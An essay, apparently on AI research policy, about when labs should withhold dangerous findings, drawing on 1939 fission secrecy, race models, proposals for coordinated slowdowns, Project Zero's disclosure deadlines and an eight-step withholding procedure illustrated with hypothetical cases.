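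The pair had also used OpenAI's tools. The company says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A scientist who wants to keep a result from a particular lab has reason to avoid that lab's products.

The episode fits the mathematician Terence Tao's observation about rumours. Rumours can be more dangerous in computer security. Willison relays Anil Madhavapeddy's point that someone who hears that a program has an unrepaired flaw can now set AI agents to find it.

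In its later dealings with mathematicians, OpenAI was willing to change how it published its work but not to stop the work itself. When it released its hundreds of manuscripts in October, it said it had drawn on their advice on publication. The mathematicians had also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, replying that such tests help it develop tools for science.

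### When physicists kept quiet about fission

Physicists faced a similar choice in early 1939, soon after learning that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those could split other nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February to raise the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals.

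Joliot-Curie's group found the extra neutrons and announced them in *Nature* in March. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues had found them too, but had asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. The Americans urged the French to withhold any further results. Joliot-Curie refused in early April, so the Americans let the journal publish their papers. Later that month his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.4). Within days, two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

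This was much like a single round of the game. One group wouldn't delay publication, so the others had little reason to. By waiting, Joliot-Curie risked losing credit for a major discovery, and he could reasonably doubt that every other laboratory would keep quiet.

Restraint worked better after the war began. In 1940 Fermi's group withheld its finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee to which American editors sent uranium papers before publishing them. The scheme was voluntary, but authors complied. Journals published their papers after the war with the original submission dates.

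Those dates gave authors less reason to publish anyway, because they could keep their priority while withholding their papers. The editors could also see who was trying to publish, and most of the authors lived in countries that were at war with Germany or expected to be. AI labs have no such editors, but they could date their work in a similar way. A lab can post a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents, and later use it to prove that it had the document on that day.

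Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement may have hindered the German nuclear programme. In 1941 German physicists measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got too high a figure. Their programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing Fermi's measurement would have exposed the mistake, but historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made to a programme that was also short of money and materials.

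The absence of papers also gave information away. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched the journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, though his letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

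Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the silence because it was sudden and covered a whole subject. A lab that publishes regularly on, say, biological design and then stops may show its rivals where to look, whereas a lab that has always kept its training methods secret reveals little by hiding one more.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

The fission researchers ended up hiding both their methods and their progress. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered openness about different kinds of information separately. He thought more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term. For the period when advanced AI arrives, he thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was still plausibly good. But he worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race so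 close that no developer could win while using a safety measure that takes extra time or reduces performance.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had used a mathematical model to explore the risk of sharing information about capabilities. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins the race. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

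In a hypothetical contest between two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.5, which results in a 50% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that one leads by 0.2. If the leader sets its level of care above 0.2, the other team can overtake it by taking almost no care. The leader therefore sets its level at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average lead over all possible pairs of capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams knew neither capability.

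A leader that knows it is far ahead can also take more care than it would if it didn't know, and in a quarter of cases the lead is larger than 0.5. The danger comes from learning that the race is close. The model also has only one race and one winner, and the teams can't make agreements. A pact would need some of the information that makes the model's race more dangerous.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published information of this kind in an essay on the company's website. He gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that uncertainty about the next token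 fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.2.

Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can learn from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. New abilities have appeared as the loss fell, and nobody predicted which ones would appear at what point. He writes that OpenAI's model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

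When a lab publishes a result such as 0.76 without its methods, rivals can't use the number to train a better model, but they can learn from it that a line of work is paying off. Cottier found that such news did more than code or weights to spur DeepMind and Google after GPT-3. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, points out that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A competitor could infer that pretraining was worth more investment again. By November 2026, the abilities of the newest models had probably made many competitors suspect that already, so the figures revealed less than similar ones would have in 2020.

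Microsoft responded by reporting a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses could be compared because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. In the race model, a leader that learned a rival was this close would become less careful. But the exchange was encouraging for a pact, because it showed that two companies could measure their models on the same scale. Anthropic had not published its own losses by the time Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public.

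A limit based on loss would also be easy to get around. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its loss, so a lab could respect the limit and work on reasoning instead. Labs also use different test texts, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

### Proposals for slowing down together

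Alaga and Schuett proposed common limits in 2023, before Pachocki's essay. Under the scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, labs would test their models for dangerous abilities and stop certain work whenever a model failed. Other labs would be told of the failure and stop related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between the labs, a shared auditor or a law. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing. It would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show compliance, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

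In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that begins with checking compliance. Each leading lab would let independent evaluators work inside it, with nearly the access of an employee, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Evaluators inside a company could notice a forbidden training run much sooner than outsiders could. In the game, if a lab can cheat unnoticed for only one round instead of four, the weight it must place on the future for restraint to last falls from 0.84 to 0.5.

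Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Altman said OpenAI would accept them too. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with some of them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Labs keep these secrets without needing a pact, and their secrecy makes a pact about the work harder to verify.

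Labs have made less headway on limiting progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits that developers could relax as safety methods improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wanted common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. No lab has yet accepted a common limit, either after this proposal or after Pachocki's essay.

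Individual labs have nevertheless held back on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also testing a rule that bars a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for 14 days after training. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

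Six weeks is a real sacrifice if the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his plan, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so it was still competing. It also has its own interest in protecting its weights from theft. These pauses show that a lab can hold back alone for some weeks, but they are little evidence of whether it could do so for a year.

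Rivals also cannot rely on Anthropic to repeat the delay. Mowshowitz notes that the company said in its share prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Labs that will hold back only if they are reassured that others will too need promises they can count on, and Anthropic told investors not to treat its call as one.

Some people doubt the plan because of Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that his company, Anthropic, is ahead and so should not decide how fast everyone else goes. An agreement that keeps all the labs where they are does favour the leader. Other critics make the opposite accusation, that Anthropic has missed its schedule and wants its rivals to wait. Both accusations are reasons to let somebody other than the labs set the limits, but neither shows that limits are a bad idea.

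### China and open weights

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese labs would carry on. Amodei put the American lead over them at six to 12 months at most. If each 60- to 90-day wait delayed American labs by its full length and Chinese labs kept their pace, two or three waits would erase a six-month lead. Open weights make the problem worse, because people who have downloaded a model can keep improving it whatever its developer promises.

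Amodei wants to slow the competition as well. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, protect models from theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has claimed that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from both measures because they would weaken its competitors, so outsiders should test that estimate before basing policy on it.

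One lab's restraint might also slow its competitors without a treaty. Some of the people who fear that China will overtake America also say that Chinese labs progress by copying American models. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether slowing the American models would then slow everyone. It probably would somewhat, because labs can't copy a model that doesn't exist. But the American lead would still shrink, since at least one Chinese lab can do more than imitate. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models when OpenAI had hidden its own.

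Neither the US nor the Chinese government has embraced a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't limit what either side builds. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think limits on speed would be too weak and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

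### "Someone else will do it"

A lab may have a reason to delay publishing a dangerous finding, or doing risky work, even if someone else will do it anyway, which is a common argument for going ahead. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that a rival publishes the same finding. The chance that one does so within a year is 93%, but the average wait is five months, long enough for defenders to repair many kinds of software. If the rivals also hold back, and the monthly chance falls to 5%, the average wait is 20 months.

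The claim that a rival will publish anyway is a good reason to publish if the rival is about to release the same thing and nobody could use the remaining time to prepare defenses. Withholding would then protect no one, and the lab would lose credit for the work. The argument is weak if a few weeks' delay would give defenders enough time, or if the rival would publish the general idea while the lab is about to publish working code.

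Researchers can also easily misjudge their rivals. In September OpenAI's researchers heard that others had already solved two famous problems, but nobody had. In 1939 Szilard's group correctly predicted that the French would publish, but two years later German physicists did not find the graphite result that Fermi's group was withholding. A lab that relies on the claim that a rival will get there anyway should be able to name the rival and say roughly when.

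A lab's own effect on the race also matters when it decides whether to do the work at all. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a lab builds a more powerful model because it expects its rivals to, and they then hurry to match it, the lab has helped to make its own prediction come true. His stronger argument is that careful developers should not leave the work to careless ones. That could justify taking part, but only if the lab is more careful than its rivals. The rivals believe the same of themselves, and outsiders can't judge without access.

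Five labs could each truthfully say that the other four would carry on if it stopped. Yet if all five stopped, the work might not happen for years. The claim can excuse a lab for not stopping alone, but not for refusing an agreement under which the others would stop too.

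## How could a developer decide what to withhold?

Until its rivals accept common limits, a lab has to decide for itself what to do with each finding. Several groups published advice on this between 2018 and 2021, and computer security researchers have long made similar decisions. The published advice and the security researchers' experience provide most of a procedure a lab could follow.

### What the published guidance adds

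In 2018, researchers studying malicious uses of AI proposed investigating two changes to how labs share research. Labs could assess the risks of some work before publishing it, starting with subjects such as computer security, though the researchers wondered whether this might be premature. Labs could also share certain results only with selected institutions that protected information well and met ethical standards. The researchers said more firmly that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect their business, and that anyone adopting restrictions should publicly explain why.

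A year later, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, divided the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. A lab could publish a paper without its code, publish both after six months, or send the code only to people it had vetted. They also described how a method leads to sustained harm. An attacker has to learn of the method, believe it would help, be able to use it, and then find it worth continuing to use. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Few people could use it yet, so the lack of misuse was weak evidence that it was harmless.

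Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, proposed criteria for restricting a result: how much harm it could do, how soon, how easily people could get it, how much skill they would need to use it, and whether anyone would foresee the misuse. A lab can't add its ratings on these criteria into a single score, because a high rating means more danger for some, such as the amount of harm, and less for others, such as the skill needed.

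Hagendorff also set out eight grades of availability, from a bare idea to a finished product. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, chose a middle grade in 2019. They published pseudocode, an outline of how the program works, but withheld the program to avoid harming online poker.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, mostly about who should assess the risks and when. Research leaders should start assessing risks early, while a team can still change its plans, and should praise people who point out dangers. Conferences should send risky papers to a separate panel with varied expertise, which should consider redaction, staged release or vetted access before rejecting a paper. The panel should not rely only on authors' own accounts of the risks, because authors who fear rejection will be tempted to leave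 out the worst ones. A lab's internal review has the same problem if researchers expect that an honest answer will keep their paper from being published.

None of these writers says how dangerous a paper must be before a lab should withhold it, or who has the authority to decide. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, list the question of who has that authority among five for the field, along with who should manage and pay for the process.

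### Written rules at a conference and a company

Under the code of ethics in its handbook for 2026 submissions, NeurIPS expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. It also expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. That rule is clear enough for a flaw in another company's chatbot, but it helps less when a lab finds a flaw in its own model, because the lab then follows its own procedure. It also helps less with a flaw in an encryption standard, which has no single owner who could repair every copy.

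NeurIPS (2026) told volunteers that a paper's acceptance depends only on the main reviews, though the main reviewers must also consider the code of ethics. Ethics review is a second round, mainly for papers that raised concerns in the first.

In a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google said it generally sought to share its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse, considering the likely benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the danger. The quoted passage doesn't specify a threshold for withholding work or who made the decision. In 2021 Partnership on AI observed that companies rarely published the details of such reviews. The later accounts of DeepMind's embargo came from unnamed staff, so outsiders can't easily hold the company to them as they could to a written policy.

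For software flaws, however, Google has a detailed public rule. Its Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. Willis (2025) announced that Big Sleep, a joint project with DeepMind that uses AI to find such flaws, would try out the same rule. At least one part of a leading AI lab therefore follows a published timetable.

### How deadlines work in software security

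Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a product's maker has 90 days to patch a flaw after the team reports it. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. For example, if the maker issues a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77.

If the maker has not released a patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway. It may grant 14 more days to a maker that commits to finishing the patch in that time, and then it publishes on day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90, because the people most likely to exploit the flaw already know about it.

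The deadline is meant to pressure the maker to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade, its researchers had let makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Attackers regularly find the same flaws independently, so users were at risk while they waited.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures are the team's own and include no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. But the team also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years, as one would expect if deadlines work.

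Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers little, because an attack usually needs several flaws in combination and the team publishes only one. Turning that flaw into a reliable attack takes skill, and people with that skill could usually find another way in. Vendors that miss the deadline for a patch also tend to release one soon afterwards. The argument depends on attacks being hard to build, so it becomes weaker if AI models can build them easily.

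Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week. It gives the maker, the product and the deadline but doesn't describe the flaw, so that companies using other firms' components in their products can prepare for a fix. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed more than 40 open reports and six that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, so the list can embarrass Google as easily as its competitors.

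The team has argued that attackers learn almost nothing from such notices, since all complex software has flaws. Madhavapeddy's warning about AI agents is a reason to check whether that is still true.

### When nobody can write a patch

Makers can't remove a cipher from millions of devices in 90 days, however much pressure they are under. Project Zero's rule would also be wrong here, because the team publishes the technical details when a maker says it can't or won't fix a flaw. This discourages makers from dismissing real problems, but if a repair is impossible, publication harms the people who own the devices. The team's reasons for thinking publication safe don't apply either, because an attacker who can break a cipher may not need a second flaw, and no patch is coming soon.

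Project Zero applies the same deadlines to hardware. Google extended the deadline in ten of 2,103 cases. The longest wait, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that could let a program read data it should not see. Google (2018) disclosed the flaws before the agreed date of 9 January because press reports and speculation had made exploitation more likely.

The developers of Linux, a free operating system, have a separate process for hardware flaws. The Linux kernel's *Embargoed hardware issues* describes a security team that sets up an encrypted mailing list for each incident and proposes which developers to tell first. Those developers must agree to a written memorandum. Project Zero prefers to tell only the maker, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and delay patches. One maker can often fix a program alone, but replacing a cipher takes many organisations,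 so a lab that has broken a cipher must accept a greater risk of leaks.

A lab in this position could schedule reviews of its decision to withhold instead of setting a publication date. At each review, it would check how much vulnerable equipment is still in use and whether anyone else has found the attack.

### A procedure in eight steps

A lab could combine this guidance as follows.

1. Name the harm and the people who would suffer it. This comes from Hagendorff's question about the size of the harm and from Kapoor and colleagues, who begin with the attackers and their resources. "Criminals could use this" is too vague. "People who steal patient records could get into hospitals that run this software" is specific enough to test.

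2. Compare the finding with what is already public. Partnership on AI advises authors to concentrate on the capability that their own paper adds, which is the basis of its marginal risk. General dangers that apply to every language model don't help a lab decide about one paper.

3. Test whether the danger is practical. Ovadya and Whittlestone ask what skills and resources an attacker would need, and whether the method would fit into a crime that people already commit. Someone who did not write the paper should run the test, preferably with the equipment an attacker would have.

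4. Estimate when others will find the same thing. This is the counterfactual delay that Cottier estimated for GPT-3. Hagendorff points out that "someone else will do it" should really be "others might do it with a certain likelihood". The lab should write down that likelihood and a date, so that it can later find out how good its guesses are.

5. Identify who could build a defence and how long they need. Shevlane and Dafoe supply the question, and Project Zero's record shows why the lab should ask for a date and not wait for the defenders to volunteer one.

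6. Choose the narrowest restriction that works. Hagendorff's grades and Ovadya and Whittlestone's three choices give the lab a range to pick from. If the danger lies in a working program, the lab can keep the program and publish the paper. If it lies in drawing attackers' attention to an idea, removing the code achieves little.

7. Set an end date and name a reviewer. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a fixed date, a review at regular intervals such as every two months, and release after an event, for instance when someone else publishes. The reviewer should come from outside the research team. For a finding that the lab may keep indefinitely, the reviewer should come from outside the lab too.

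8. Say publicly that the lab is holding something back, unless that would itself reveal the finding. The researchers of 2018 wanted labs to state their reasons, and Project Zero shows that a notice can be useful without any technical detail. Hagendorff adds that society can't prepare for a danger it has never heard of.

Most papers would need only the first step, which might take an hour. A slow review of every paper would make researchers resent the process or look for ways round it.

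The last two steps also make it harder to disguise a commercial secret as a safety measure. Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, but an announced reason and date would give them something to check. A lab that only wants to keep a valuable method from competitors can say so and skip the procedure.

Judging papers one at a time can miss some risks. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that two pieces of research that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and that progress can be so gradual that no single paper seems risky enough to withhold. A lab could partly address this by reviewing a whole line of research once a year.

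### A training method that cuts costs by a third

Suppose a lab discovers how to cut the cost of training a model by a third without lowering its quality. The lab expects its closest rival to find the method in three months. The method works on ordinary hardware, and nobody at the lab can name anyone whom publishing it would hurt.

A lab that takes the concrete-harm position stops at the first step and publishes. It might still keep the method secret to protect its sales, but it would have no safety reason to.

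A lab that accepts the acceleration argument gives a different answer at the first step, because it thinks the harm falls on everyone. At the second step, it finds that the method is worth about 4.4 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. At the fourth step, it finds that silence has a limited benefit, because the rival will have the method in three months anyway. Safety researchers and governments could use that time. The lab would therefore withhold the method, say nothing about it, and reconsider after three months or as soon as a rival published something similar.

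The two labs disagree about whether to keep the method secret to prevent a harm that nobody has measured, even if they agree on every number here. The first lab wants evidence before it withholds anything, while the second thinks waiting for evidence is too risky.

If the rival were going to publish next week, withholding would gain almost no time, so both labs would have reason to publish. If the method automated AI research instead of making training cheaper, the second lab's case would be stronger, because its rival would keep the extra progress even after the lab's secret was out.

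The first lab would change its mind if cheaper training let more people afford something dangerous. Suppose a model that helps design viruses costs $3 million to train. Cutting the cost to $2 million would add few potential attackers, because most people who can't raise $3 million can't raise $2 million either. Cutting it to $30,000 would add many, and the lab could then describe who they were and what they might do.

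Small savings can have the same effect. If their savings all combined, six methods that each cut the cost by a third would reduce it by 91%, to about $263,000. The first lab would have approved each paper because it found no victim at step one. Ovadya and Whittlestone had this gradual progress in mind, and it is the best reason for a supporter of the concrete-harm position to take cheaper training seriously. The sensible response is probably to guard against the dangerous uses, for example by restricting the biological data that the model needs, because cheaper training also benefits hospitals, universities and everyone else who trains models.

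### A practical attack on a widely used cipher

Suppose a lab's model finds a way to recover the secret key of a cipher that browsers, bank cards and door locks all use. The attack takes a day and $10,000 of rented computing power, and no earlier attack is nearly as fast or cheap. An outside cryptographer chooses several keys, and the lab recovers them all.

The first three steps are quick. The victims are the people and companies that rely on the cipher, publication would greatly increase what attackers can do, and the attack works. The fourth step is harder. With HAWK, people using two companies' models found different attacks within weeks of each other, so the lab shouldn't count on having years before someone else finds an attack.

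Some defenders need much more time than others. Suppose the large internet companies can switch ciphers within two months of a private warning, but everyone else needs 36 months from the day they hear of the problem. Suppose also that attackers will find the attack after 12 months if nobody says anything in public, or one month after a public warning that names the cipher. The table shows how long each group would be exposed.

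| When the lab warns the public | When attackers find the attack | Large companies exposed for | Everyone else exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 1 | 1 month | 35 months |
| After two months | Month 3 | No time | 35 months |
| Never | Month 12 | No time | 36 months |

The two-month wait protects the large companies without making anyone else worse off. Never publishing is no better for everyone else, because they start replacing their equipment only when the attacks begin. It also leaves more recorded messages for an attacker to read later.

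The lab should therefore tell the large companies, the standards body and the government immediately, and warn the public two months later. It should keep the method secret for longer, though with these figures that gains only a month, because attackers find the method a month after the warning anyway. If they needed ten months, secrecy would gain ten. Helping people replace their equipment faster could matter more than either choice, since cutting the replacement time from 36 months to 24 would remove a year of exposure.

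The lab would name an outside reviewer and reconsider its decision every two months. It would say nothing in public for the first two months, because naming the cipher would give attackers the clue they need. A notice that left out the name might only start rumours about all the other ciphers.

Different facts would lead to a different decision. If the attack needed 2^105 chosen messages, as the one on seven-round AES did, the lab could publish immediately. If only a few programs used the cipher and their makers could patch them, Project Zero's 90- and 30-day timetable would be reasonable. If criminals were already using the attack, the lab should warn the public at once, because waiting would keep the news only from the people at risk.

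### A proof with no known misuse

Finally, suppose a model proves a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody can think of a way to hurt anyone with the proof, so the lab can stop at the first step and publish.

A theorem could have a misuse that nobody has thought of, and mathematicians may be the wrong people to ask. Partnership on AI suggests that authors should think harder about consequences the more their work contributes. For a major theorem about primes, the lab could ask a cryptographer to spend a few days looking for a connection to encryption. Months of secret review would be excessive without a specific worry.

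The lab may also want to check that the proof is right, which it can do before announcing anything, as mathematicians often do. Once it has announced the result, it should also publish the proof, with the note on unfinished checking that AGMAI recommends.

A lab worried about accelerating AI development might also hesitate to publish a famous proof because it would show rivals how capable its model is. But news of success can spur competitors even without the proof, as a rumour about OpenAI and the Millennium problems helped to do. If the lab announces the theorem but withholds the proof, it still causes the acceleration and loses the scientific benefit. To avoid the acceleration, it would have to withhold both.

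The decision would change if the cryptographer found that one step of the proof gave a fast way to factor large numbers. RSA encryption depends on factoring being slow, so the lab would have a practical attack on it and should treat the paper like the broken cipher. The lab could perhaps publish the theorem without that step, but only if experts couldn't easily work out what was missing.

Mathematicians might not agree to wait before publishing. Hagendorff cites work in which mathematicians were asked what they would do with a fast factoring algorithm. They typically answered that they would post it online immediately, because they had a right to publish their own mathematics. A lab that wants its researchers to withhold such a result should therefore agree on terms with them before they start, including how they will get credit for work that nobody else can read.
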